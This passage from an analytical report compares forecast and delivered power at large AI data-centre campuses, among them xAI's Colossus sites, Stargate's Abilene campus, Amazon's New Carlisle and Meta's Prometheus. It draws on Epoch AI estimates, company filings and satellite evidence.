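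No company can use more power for AI than the whole world does, so comparing the result with the world total would have exposed the mistake. Friedman also assumed that the chips run at full load all the time, while the supplement's figures are for peak power. Even with the right number of chips, his result would have been too high as an average.

The reader who corrected Friedman put the peak at 7.7 GW for 14 million H100e. That was much closer, but the reader applied the newest chip's efficiency to hardware of every age. At the 620 W average, 14 million H100e would need 8.7 GW. The supplement's hardware for December 2027 would need 10 or 11 GW, so Friedman's figure was six to seven times too high. The reader said he was off by an order of magnitude, which is true only when his figure is compared with the unexplained 5.4 GW.

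Friedman's broader argument that electricity is the real bottleneck for AI does not depend on the 70 GW figure. In the blogger Zvi's round-up of reactions to AI 2027, commenters disagreed about whether the supplement had dealt with this bottleneck. One thought it assumed that AI companies would buy up existing and planned power capacity. Another objected that it did not model permits, grid queues or competition from other industries, and that most planned grid expansion already had customers waiting.

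The objection is correct about the method. Dean calculated power from chips and didn't reduce the number of chips in use if electricity was unavailable. His limits are on packaging and memory. If power ran short, factories could still make all the chips in the forecast, but some would sit in storage until a site was ready. The world could then own 100 million H100e and draw much less than 62 GW.

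## Measure what a campus delivers: the case of Colossus

To find out how many of the world's AI chips are running, an auditor has to examine individual sites.

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are data centres that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and Epoch AI's dataset now lists the owner as SpaceXAI. Musk often announces the size of these sites, and satellites have photographed them many times, so his announcements are unusually easy to check.

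### Evidence available from outside

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction dates, cooling units, generators, substations | Sharp images are infrequent, and the chips are indoors |
| Air permits | Number and size of generators or gas turbines | Plans change, and sites install spare generators |
| Utility filings and statements | Grid power requested or connected | The site may draw much less |
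| Company statements | Chip counts and gigawatts | Often targets, with no definition of the unit |
| Chip counts | IT power, when multiplied by power per chip | May include chips that are not yet running |

A data centre needs chips, cooling and electricity to run, so its delivered capacity is the most that all three can support. A building with cooling for 500 MW but only 200 MW of chips has delivered 200 MW.

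The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* names two main efforts to track data centres this way. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, while Epoch AI publishes its dataset and method. But the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat every step.

### How Epoch AI estimates power

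Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out two ways to estimate a site's IT power. The first uses cooling equipment:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, compared with about 212 MW calculated from the water flow in a permit.

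The second way uses the number of chips:

*IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14*

The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more, but it rarely knows how many chips a site has.

It calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by a "peak PUE", which is based on capacity instead of energy used over time. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence for a site.

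The cooling model can be too high or too low by a factor of two, because operators can run the same equipment at different settings, but its results have been between 77% and 118% of the available reference values. Overall, Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and a start date to be within six months. An estimate of 500 MW therefore has an 80% range of roughly 360 to 700 MW.

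Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model doesn't work for them.

In late November 2026 the dataset covered 96 sites. Epoch AI estimated that they had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, and that they made up 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and many sites below 100 MW are missing. The dataset is therefore much better for checking a single large campus than for adding up a world total.

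An auditor should also be careful about using Epoch AI's separate dataset of chip owners as an independent check. Its figures for xAI come from the same analysis of xAI's data centres, so the two datasets would agree even if that analysis were wrong.

### Colossus 1

The entries below are from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

| Date | H100e | IT power | Main evidence or change |
|---|---|---|---|
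| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | First entry with chips running |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | Expansion |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | Another 30,000 B200s |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | Fewer chillers, third substation not connected |
| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | Third substation expected to supply power |
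| 15 June 2026 | 276,000 | 340 MW | No major change since February |

The drop in September 2025 probably reflects a change of cooling system. The company had removed some air-cooled chillers while it was still adding the large cooling towers meant to replace them. A third substation also looked complete but had no visible connection to the building. Epoch AI lowered its estimate by 72 MW, although nothing in the images suggests that any chips left the site.

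The date of the return to 340 MW is less certain than it appears in the table. Construction was still visible on 19 October, and the November entry is based on an expectation that the substation would start supplying the building in the autumn. An image from February 2026 shows the cables in place and all the chillers disconnected or gone. The site could have returned to full capacity at any time between 19 October and the February image.

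The drop may also have been smaller. On 16 September 2025, one day before the image that led to the lower estimate, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described Colossus 1 as fully operational at about 300 MW. This figure is 12% more than 268 MW, well within the dataset's margin of error.

For 2026, the company's figures and the outside estimate agree. Quartz (2026) reported that when Anthropic rented the whole site in May, the two companies gave its size as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. In September, Musk listed 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, a total of 230,000 chips.

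The name "GB200" can cause a counting error, because one GB200 unit contains two B200 chips. Epoch AI has found that companies usually mean single B200 chips when they give a number of GB200s. An auditor who took the number to mean two-chip units would count 60,000 B200s at Colossus 1 instead of 30,000.

### Colossus 2

Work on the second site began in February 2025. The next entries are from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

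| Date | H100e | IT power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | Operating |
| 6 April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | Operating |
| 15 June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | Operating |
| 25 February 2027 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | Projected |

The figures through June 2026 appear to come from SpaceX's S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s with over 400 MW. Epoch AI interprets "compute power" as the power of the AI servers alone. Multiplying the running totals of 210, 430 and 830 MW by 1.14 and rounding gives exactly 239, 490 and 946 MW.

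The satellite images therefore provide a check on the company's figures. In September 2025 analysts counted 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, which fits the first cluster. In June 2026 they estimated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the electricity supply about 900 MW. Both estimates are roughly consistent with 946 MW, but a strict auditor would use the lowest of the three figures, 850 MW, as the delivered capacity.

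Musk's public claims were much higher than these figures. In a post on 17 January 2026 that 3DTested reproduced, he called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised 1.5 GW in April. Satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW.

The table below compares the dataset with his claims and with two figures that SpaceX reported for the whole company. The June figure is from Heffernan's *SpaceX*, and the September figure is from Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*.

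| Claim | Date it applies to | Claimed | IT power in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Colossus 2 | 17 January 2026 | 1 GW | 239 MW |
| Musk, Colossus 2 | April 2026 | 1.5 GW | 490 MW |
| SpaceX, all sites | 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.30 GW |
| SpaceX, all sites | 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 1.30 GW, from June evidence |

The difference between IT power and facility power cannot explain the January gap, because 239 MW of IT power is only about 335 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Colossus 2 came close to a gigawatt of IT power in June, five months after the post. It is projected to reach 1.5 GW in February 2027, which would be ten months late.

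SpaceX's reports are much closer to the outside estimate. Its June figure is 7% higher than the dataset's total for Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and a small site in Atlanta. According to Heffernan, the company calculates "nameplate compute draw" by multiplying the number of chips it has installed by the power each one draws. The result can therefore include chips that are idle or do not yet have electricity.

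Colossus 2 also provides a check on Dean's estimate of power per chip. The site has 946 MW of IT power for 1,112,000 H100e, or about 850 W per H100e. Dean allowed 680 W for the B200 generation, a figure probably meant to include cooling. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the site's facility power would be about 1,190 W per H100e, 75% above his figure. Even at a more efficient site with a PUE of 1.14, it would be 970 W.

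If Colossus 2 is typical of new Nvidia sites, the gigawatts Dean forecast would run far fewer H100e than he predicted, though one campus is not enough to establish the world average.

### Turbines and batteries

Colossus 1's grid supply was too small for its chips. In 2025 the local utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, were to supply 150 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. The chips already needed 278 MW of IT power, plus cooling. xAI made up the difference with on-site gas turbines.

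It also installed Tesla Megapacks, container-sized batteries that cover outages and periods of high demand. They have to recharge, so they don't add to the energy available over a day. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that each unit holds more than 3.9 MWh and that Colossus 1 had 168 of them in May 2025 (*SpaceX установила аккумуляторы Tesla Megapack на $250 млн на площадке будущего дата-центра*, 2026). Together they would hold about 655 MWh, enough to supply 150 MW for a little over four hours.

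xAI relied on its own generation at Colossus 2 from the start. It put the turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai, only Colossus 1 drew firm power from the grid in June 2026.

This shortened the time to power. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 239 MW in less than eight months, and to 946 MW in under sixteen. TVA announced a connection to its grid about thirteen months after the first cluster started. A developer that waited for the same connection would have had no capacity there during that time.

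A long queue for grid power is weak evidence that a campus will be late, because gas turbines can power it before the grid connection is ready. The developer then needs equipment, a gas supply and air permits.

### The permit disputes

Environmental and civil rights groups have challenged xAI's turbines at both sites. According to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, relaying a report by the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, the company used a loophole in the Clean Air Act to run up to 35 turbines for a year without a permit. The many turbine counts that have come out of the dispute measure different things.

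| Date | Turbines | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 35, or 422 MW | Turbines in dispute at Colossus 1 |
| 2025 | 15 | Turbines that regulators allowed until 2027 |
| February 2026 | 27 | Southaven turbines that campaigners said had no permit |
| March 2026 | 41, or 1.2 GW | Turbines with a permit for a permanent plant |
| July 2026 | 69 | Turbines the company agreed to remove within a year |
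| November 2026 | 89, or about 2.5 GW | Turbines on site for Colossus 2 |

The turbines also vary in size, so a count alone is a poor guide to power. The 35 at Colossus 1 averaged 12 MW each, while the 89 at Colossus 2 average 28 MW.

The November figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, which also reports 1,377 Megapacks. Mississippi is letting SpaceX run the extra turbines temporarily, but the company has promised to phase them out by July 2027. After that, it may run only about 1.24 GW of its own turbines. Even with 1.2 GW from the grid, the campus would have about 2.4 GW of facility power, or 1.7 GW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

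A lawsuit over the Southaven plant by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, could change this timetable. The company failed to get the case dismissed. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that in November Mississippi regulators upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines.

In a separate dispute, SpaceXAI reported in October that the state had accused its subsidiary of starting construction at three sites before a stormwater permit covered them. The state sought about $6.1 million in fines. Filings like these can help an auditor date a project because they may record when work started.

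### Colossus 2 from October to December 2026

Musk announced on 29 November that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA at 500 kilovolts, which would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power" (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). TVA soon confirmed the connection, but not the amount of power or how much was available immediately. The company had in August asked TVA for a direct supply, according to Hardiman in *SpaceXAI asks for more power*.

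Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW in November, second to Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. But the dataset's latest sharp image of Colossus 2 is from 23 June, so the figure is probably out of date.

Musk's chip counts suggest that the site has more IT power than the 946 MW estimated from the S-1. On 25 September he wrote that it had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, 110,000 more chips than in the S-1 figures. If the extra chips each use as much power as those in the last expansion, they add about 230 MW and bring the site to roughly 1.2 GW. SpaceX's reported total rose by 0.3 GW between June and September, which supports this estimate.

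He expected another 220,000 GB300s to be running in early October, 220,000 more in November and, with luck, a further 220,000 by late December. At the same power per chip, Colossus 2 would reach about 2.1 GW of IT power by the end of November and 2.5 GW by the end of the year.

These plans include new buildings. ServerNews listed two additional sites in Southaven, called Gun Range and Spam, with about 420,000 chips between them. Musk expected Gun Range to start by the end of November and Spam in December. Tom's Hardware noted that aerial photographs showed rapid construction but not whether the buildings contained any chips. Skidmore reported on 1 December that two additional buildings were still due to start operating and would raise the site's capacity to 1.7 GW.

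At full output, the turbines and the new grid connection could together supply about 3.5 GW. That is enough for Musk's November figure, including the power needed for cooling, so his schedule now depends on the chips and the cooling equipment.

For early December 2026, an auditor could therefore use 0.95 GW of IT power as the last independent estimate and 1.2 GW as the best current one. To support a figure near 2 GW, the auditor would need new images of the cooling equipment, or a company filing that separates running chips from installed ones. The full 1.2 million chips would also be difficult to power after July 2027 unless SpaceX finds another source, because they would need 2.5 GW of IT power, more than the permitted turbines and grid could supply even without cooling.

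### Common errors in reading campus figures

Colossus 2's 946 MW of IT power would be about 1.3 GW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. Comparing 946 MW directly with AI 2027's figures would therefore understate the site's power by almost 30%. Epoch AI puts average draw at data centres of this kind at 60% to 80% of capacity.

Generating capacity is a poor measure of load. In May 2025, the 35 turbines at Colossus 1 could produce 422 MW and the grid could supply another 150 MW, for a total of 572 MW. This was about twice the site's IT power at the time, 278 MW. At sites that use the grid, the permit usually covers backup generators instead. Developers often size these for the site's full peak load, but some of the largest AI data centres have much less backup than that.

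Chip announcements can refer to chips that a company has ordered, received, installed or switched on. Musk's total of about 1.2 million for Colossus 2 is a target for the end of the year, and by his own count fewer than half of those chips were running in September. Skidmore cautions that some of the capacity Musk claims around Memphis may be installed but have no electricity.

People who cite a dataset can mistake planned capacity for current capacity. Citing Epoch AI's database, Heffernan wrote that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had 1,632 MW "live" in October 2026. Yet in November the largest operating site in that database had only 1,037 MW. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will reach 1,676 MW in January 2028, so Heffernan's figure was almost certainly a projection.

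Rented sites are easy to count twice. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses all of them, so the same 340 MW can appear in both companies' totals. An audit of world power should count each site once, under its owner. To measure one developer's power, the audit should count the sites that developer uses, including those it rents. Colossus 2 is harder to divide among developers because Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users but does not give their shares.

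## Compare announced with delivered capacity: Stargate and other large campuses

Stargate is a programme by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to build data centres for OpenAI. Its usual headline figure is 10 GW, the same as AI 2027's figure for OpenBrain in December 2027. Stargate's figure is announced capacity, so the match does not support the forecast. In early December 2026 only one of its American sites was running, with somewhere between 0.9 and 1.2 GW of facility power.

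### What the partners announced

| Date | Announcement | OpenAI's total at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately | No figure in gigawatts |
| July 2025 | Agreement between OpenAI and Oracle for another 4.5 GW | Over 5 GW |
| September 2025 | Five more American sites | Nearly 7 GW and over $400 billion |
| October 2025 | A site in Saline Township, Michigan | Over 8 GW and over $450 billion |
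| August 2026 | OpenAI's lease of a separate 10 GW campus | No combined figure |

The partners launched Stargate at the White House, with the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX as a fourth investor. Epoch AI also describes it as a $500 billion project. OpenAI added the gigawatt figure later, and the news aggregator gentic.news describes the whole programme as a 10 GW commitment.

Announced spending is a poor guide to power capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the capital cost of the programme's first campus at $31.2 billion for 824 MW of IT power. At that price, the 6.9 GW of IT power planned for the seven American sites would cost about $260 billion, roughly half of the announced sum. The rest may cover more expensive chips, later upgrades or further sites.

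Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the lease in the last row is with SB Energy, a SoftBank company. The lease is for 10 GW, as much as the original Stargate target. When OpenAI signed it, Stargate had about 0.4 GW of IT power running in the United States.

### Seven sites, one of them running

The next table combines an April 2026 survey by Epoch AI with the planned IT power from Epoch's later dataset. Oracle will own the chips at five of the sites, and SoftBank will own those at Milam County and Lordstown.

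| Site | Planned facility power | Planned IT power | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 824 MW | Running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 1,400 MW | Roofing on the first building in April |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 1,750 MW | Foundation work in February |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 857 MW | Steel frame and some roofing in March |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 902 MW | Foundation work in February |
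| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 988 MW | Foundation work in March |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | 214 MW | Some cleared land in February |
| All seven | Over 9 GW | 6.9 GW | |

Some developers announce IT power and others announce facility power. Vantage, which is building the Shackelford County campus, gives its size as 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI converted this to about 2 GW of facility power, because closed-loop cooling in a hot climate uses a lot of electricity. Adding up the developers' own figures therefore mixes the two measures.

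The later sources do not show a second site running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed no IT power there in July, and its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still described that campus as under construction in September. Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW of a Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in early December, but that projection should not count as delivered capacity yet.

Construction dates can also be misleading. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, reported the groundbreaking at the Michigan site in June, but a satellite image from March already showed foundation work, and Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the last quarter of 2025. Vantage's date for its first Shackelford building, late 2026, is for handing the building over to the tenant, who then has to install and test the chips.

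By early December 2026, almost halfway through its announced four-year investment period, Stargate had delivered 9% to 12% of its 10 GW in the United States. Large campuses deliver most of their power late in construction, so the programme could still meet its target. In July, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), citing the trade publication Datacenter Knowledge, described the programme as facing serious risks.

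### Abilene, building by building

According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, Lancium owns the Abilene campus site, and Crusoe built eight data-centre buildings there, which it leases to Oracle. Oracle runs the computing capacity for OpenAI. Each building has about 50,000 Nvidia chips and 103 MW of IT power.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Satellite image and an announcement by Crusoe |
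| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with later images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate, one month after Oracle reported 200 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

An earlier version of the dataset listed 105 MW for September 2025 and 211 MW for December. Epoch AI has since lowered these figures to 103 and 206 MW, which match the power per building reported by Crusoe and Oracle.

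Crusoe said in March 2025 that it expected to supply power to the first two buildings in the first half of that year and to the other six in mid-2026. The first Nvidia racks arrived in June 2025, so the first two buildings may have had power on time. But Building 1 was not fully operational until late September, and Building 2 not until about late December. Of the other six, two were running by mid-2026, two were ready by 10 September, and the last two followed in November at the earliest.

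How fast the project looks depends on the start and end dates used. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 12 months for the first two buildings, from the start of vertical construction to Crusoe's announcement that they were operational. That was the fastest timeline Cleanview had measured. From land clearing to full operation, Building 1 took 16 months and Building 2 took almost 19.

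In spring 2026, Epoch AI relied on satellite images and overestimated how much capacity was running here. On 17 April, it estimated that four buildings were running with 600 MW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* converts this to about 300 MW of facility power, so the estimate was about twice the true figure. Comparing the estimate directly with Oracle's 200 MW would make it look three times too high.

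Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from the outside in a March image. Fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two buildings, which was the main sign that they were still starting up.

The last two buildings are still uncertain because images do not show whether the chips are in place. Epoch AI estimated their start date by comparing Building 8 in March 2026 with Building 3 in September 2025. It assumed that Building 3 had started seven months later, in April, and allowed the same time for Building 8. Its timeline now has Building 3 starting in late May, which makes the gap eight months and moves Building 8 to late November.

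*Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reported on 25 November that Oracle had not confirmed the last two buildings. For early December, an auditor should use 618 MW of IT power, or about 0.9 GW of facility power, as the confirmed figure, and 824 MW, or 1.2 GW, as the best estimate. Even the confirmed figure includes an assumption. Oracle said it had "delivered" the capacity to its customer, which Epoch AI takes to mean that the chips were ready to use, since Oracle owns the chips and not the buildings.

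Abilene provides a second check on the power each chip needs. Its planned 1.2 GW for 1,019,000 H100e is about 1,180 W each, almost the same as the 1,190 W calculated for Colossus 2. The agreement is useful evidence because the chip counts come from different companies, although both results depend on an estimated PUE. At two of the largest Nvidia campuses, each H100e therefore needs about 75% more facility power than Dean forecast for this generation of chips.

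### The Abilene expansion

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW of facility power but had dropped the plan by March 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on a 900 MW site next to the Abilene campus.

The reason is less clear. gentic.news blames the grid, which it says could not supply the extra power on a timetable OpenAI would accept. It also suggests that Nvidia's next generation of chips needs purpose-built halls. Microsoft's decision to build next door suggests that the power could be supplied, but too late for OpenAI's plans.

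An auditor should subtract this 0.9 GW from OpenAI's planned capacity but count it under Microsoft in a worldwide total. Older articles still list 2.1 GW for OpenAI's campus, so adding Microsoft's site to that figure would count the expansion twice.

### New Carlisle

Amazon built its New Carlisle campus in Indiana for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and filled it with its own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives the following stages:

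| Date | Buildings running | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW |
| 23 December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW |
| 23 March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW |
| 19 October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW |

The campus has no large cooling units outside, so most of these dates are based on the age of the roofs and the state of the backup generators. One check is an October 2025 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, a number consistent with seven buildings.

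The October 2026 figure of 1,037 MW began as a projection, and Epoch AI now lists it as current capacity. But Epoch AI's latest sharp image is from 3 June, when workers were still installing equipment around the last two buildings. The figure is therefore an estimate based on typical construction times, and a strict auditor would use 910 MW until there is a newer image.

Amazon described its Indiana campus as fully operational in October 2025, but this referred to a phase of the project. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), seven of 30 planned buildings were running, and the site will eventually draw 2.2 GW. With a peak PUE of 1.2, those seven buildings had about 0.48 GW of facility power, or 22% of the final capacity.

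### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a group of AI data centres. The site in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, opened in October 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists its IT power as 321 MW at opening and 636 MW from June 2026. Epoch AI projects no further growth at the site, although two more buildings are under construction on the same campus for a tenant Epoch AI has not identified.

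Microsoft's other site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, opened close to its promised date. In September 2025, the company said it would come online in early 2026, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Details $7 Billion Future of Wisconsin AI Data Center* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the start to 16 April 2026, with 369 MW. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described it that month as ahead of schedule. Microsoft later called the site "fully operational", according to Baxtel, but that again refers to one phase, because 369 MW is 16% of the IT power planned for the whole campus.

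Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin campus would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027 with four very large buildings. Microsoft has since replaced part of that plan with nine smaller buildings during construction, and the projected completion has moved to May 2028. The new plan comes to about 3.2 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, nearly the same as the original projection.

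The two sites together have about 1 GW of IT power. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that a dedicated network connects them so they can train models together. A test of when each campus was finished still needs to count them separately.

### Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, combines ordinary data centres, rented buildings and weatherproof tents. Economy Middle East reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised in July 2025 to launch it in 2026 as a 1 GW cluster. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists its IT power at 368 MW in January 2026, 471 MW on 31 August and an estimated 676 MW on 30 November.

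Electricity supply seems to have been the main cause of delay. In May, most of the southern tents looked structurally complete, but the gas plant beside them was still under construction. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tents. About 69% of the plant's 200 MW was also running, which roughly matches the share of tents giving off heat. Another set of tents to the north also looked finished, but no turbines at its gas plant were running in mid-August.

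On-site gas let xAI start Colossus early, but at Prometheus the gas plants delayed the start-up of finished buildings. The November figure relies on documents that listed completion dates in late 2026, so 471 MW is the last estimate backed by direct evidence.

It is also unclear what Meta includes in its 1 GW figure. measuredai's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* counts nearby rented and cloud capacity when it credits Meta with reaching 1 GW. Epoch AI counts less. In April 2026, it removed five data centres and one tent from its definition of the site after an industry expert explained that they were not part of the AI cluster. This reduced the site's planned compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

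Hyperion, Meta's larger campus in Louisiana, had no running capacity in 2026. A company spokesperson said in 2025 that the campus would have 2 GW by 2030 and 5 GW some years later. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* found no concrete evidence so far that the site alone will reach 5 GW.

New power stations for Hyperion were due to enter service on 1 December 2026 for a load of 1.8 GW, but the first phase of the data centre is due in January 2028. Treating the power supply as delivered capacity would therefore count Hyperion 13 months too early.

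### Five campuses that were due to reach 1 GW

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI projected that five campuses would probably pass 1 GW of total facility power between January and July 2026. It put total facility power at about 1.3 times IT power. *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness, mistakenly presented a similar timeline as one for IT power. The mistake matters because by early December 2026 only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had an estimated 1 GW of IT power.

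The table below tests the projection in the correct unit. It uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle, 1.46 for Abilene (the ratio of its planned facility power to its planned IT power) and 1.4 for the others.

| Campus | Projected month for 1 GW | IT power that month | Facility power that month | Reached 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 626 MW | 0.75 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 239 MW | 0.33 GW | June 2026 |
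| Fairwater Atlanta (Fayetteville) | March 2026 | 321 MW | 0.45 GW | Not yet, 0.89 GW since June |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 368 MW | 0.52 GW | Not yet, about 0.95 GW at the end of November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 412 MW | 0.60 GW | November 2026, unconfirmed |

No campus reached 1 GW in its projected month. At that point, the campuses had on average a little over half of their projected power. New Carlisle was two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were each about four months late. Prometheus was still below 1 GW more than six months after its projected date.

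Fayetteville's shortfall probably has a different cause, a slight overestimate of the site's size. Epoch AI had described it as "borderline 1 GW", and the four buildings it counts there are now complete at about 0.89 GW. The site will therefore not reach 1 GW unless Microsoft takes more buildings.

The individual delays are not very precise. Epoch AI's power estimates have a wide enough margin of error that Fayetteville and Prometheus could actually be above 1 GW, and the start dates can also be off by months. But all five are late, which would happen only about 3% of the time if early and late results were equally likely and independent.

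Part of the explanation is Epoch AI's method, which dates each milestone in a buildout timeline to the earliest point at which it expects the site to reach it. Epoch AI also assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, unless power or cooling is missing. One New Carlisle building took more than seven months, and the estimate for the campus's newest two buildings is now nine months.

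The total was much more accurate than the individual dates. At the end of July 2026, the five campuses had a combined facility power of about 4.4 GW, 12% less than 5 GW. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed 1 GW by then, which made up for some of the shortfall elsewhere. The combined total passed 5 GW by about the start of November. It was about 6 GW by the end of that month, when Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW of IT power.

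### Which announcements predicted delivery

Requests for grid power were the worst guide to delivered capacity. According to Kern, the queue at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has reached 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. Developers can request power for the same project at several sites. The chair of the state's utility commission expects much of the load will never come.

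Programme totals were also poor guides to near-term capacity, even for programmes that were being built. Stargate had work under way at all seven American sites by April 2026, but its 10 GW total did not show how much capacity would be running by a particular month. The same is true of the final size of a single campus, such as Hyperion's 5 GW.

The most accurate announcements were dates for individual buildings that were already standing. Microsoft promised its first Wisconsin building for early 2026, and it started operating in mid-April. A regulatory filing gave late March as the completion date for Building 4 at Abilene, which was probably running about two months later. These are only two cases, and both projects were well financed and already had a customer.

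Statements that gave a number for megawatts already delivered were even more reliable. The 200 MW Oracle reported in April corrected an estimate from satellite images, and the 618 MW it reported in September exactly matched the capacity of six buildings. Such statements still need an outside check, especially when the speaker does not define the unit, as Musk's claim of a gigawatt at Colossus 2 shows.

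For a large campus with visible construction and a projected date less than a year away, an auditor should allow about four extra months and leave open the possibility of a longer delay. Four months is short for a construction project, but it matters here because the forecast has the world's AI power nearly doubling during 2026. If data-centre delays made chips everywhere start running four months later than planned, the supplement's figure for the end of 2026 would fall from 29 GW to about 23 GW.

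## Check the leading developer's power

In the forecast, OpenBrain has 2 GW of facility power in late 2025 and 4 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, but real developers tend to report IT power. At a PUE of 1.3, the average across the sites in Epoch AI's dataset, OpenBrain's IT power is about 1.5 GW in late 2025 and 3.1 to 4.6 GW at the end of 2026.

### Which company to compare with OpenBrain

Dean's projection can apply to any of the top one to three companies. He estimated that at the end of 2024 OpenAI had 5% of the world's AI compute, Anthropic had 4%, and Google's work on advanced AI had 6%, which does not clearly put OpenAI first.

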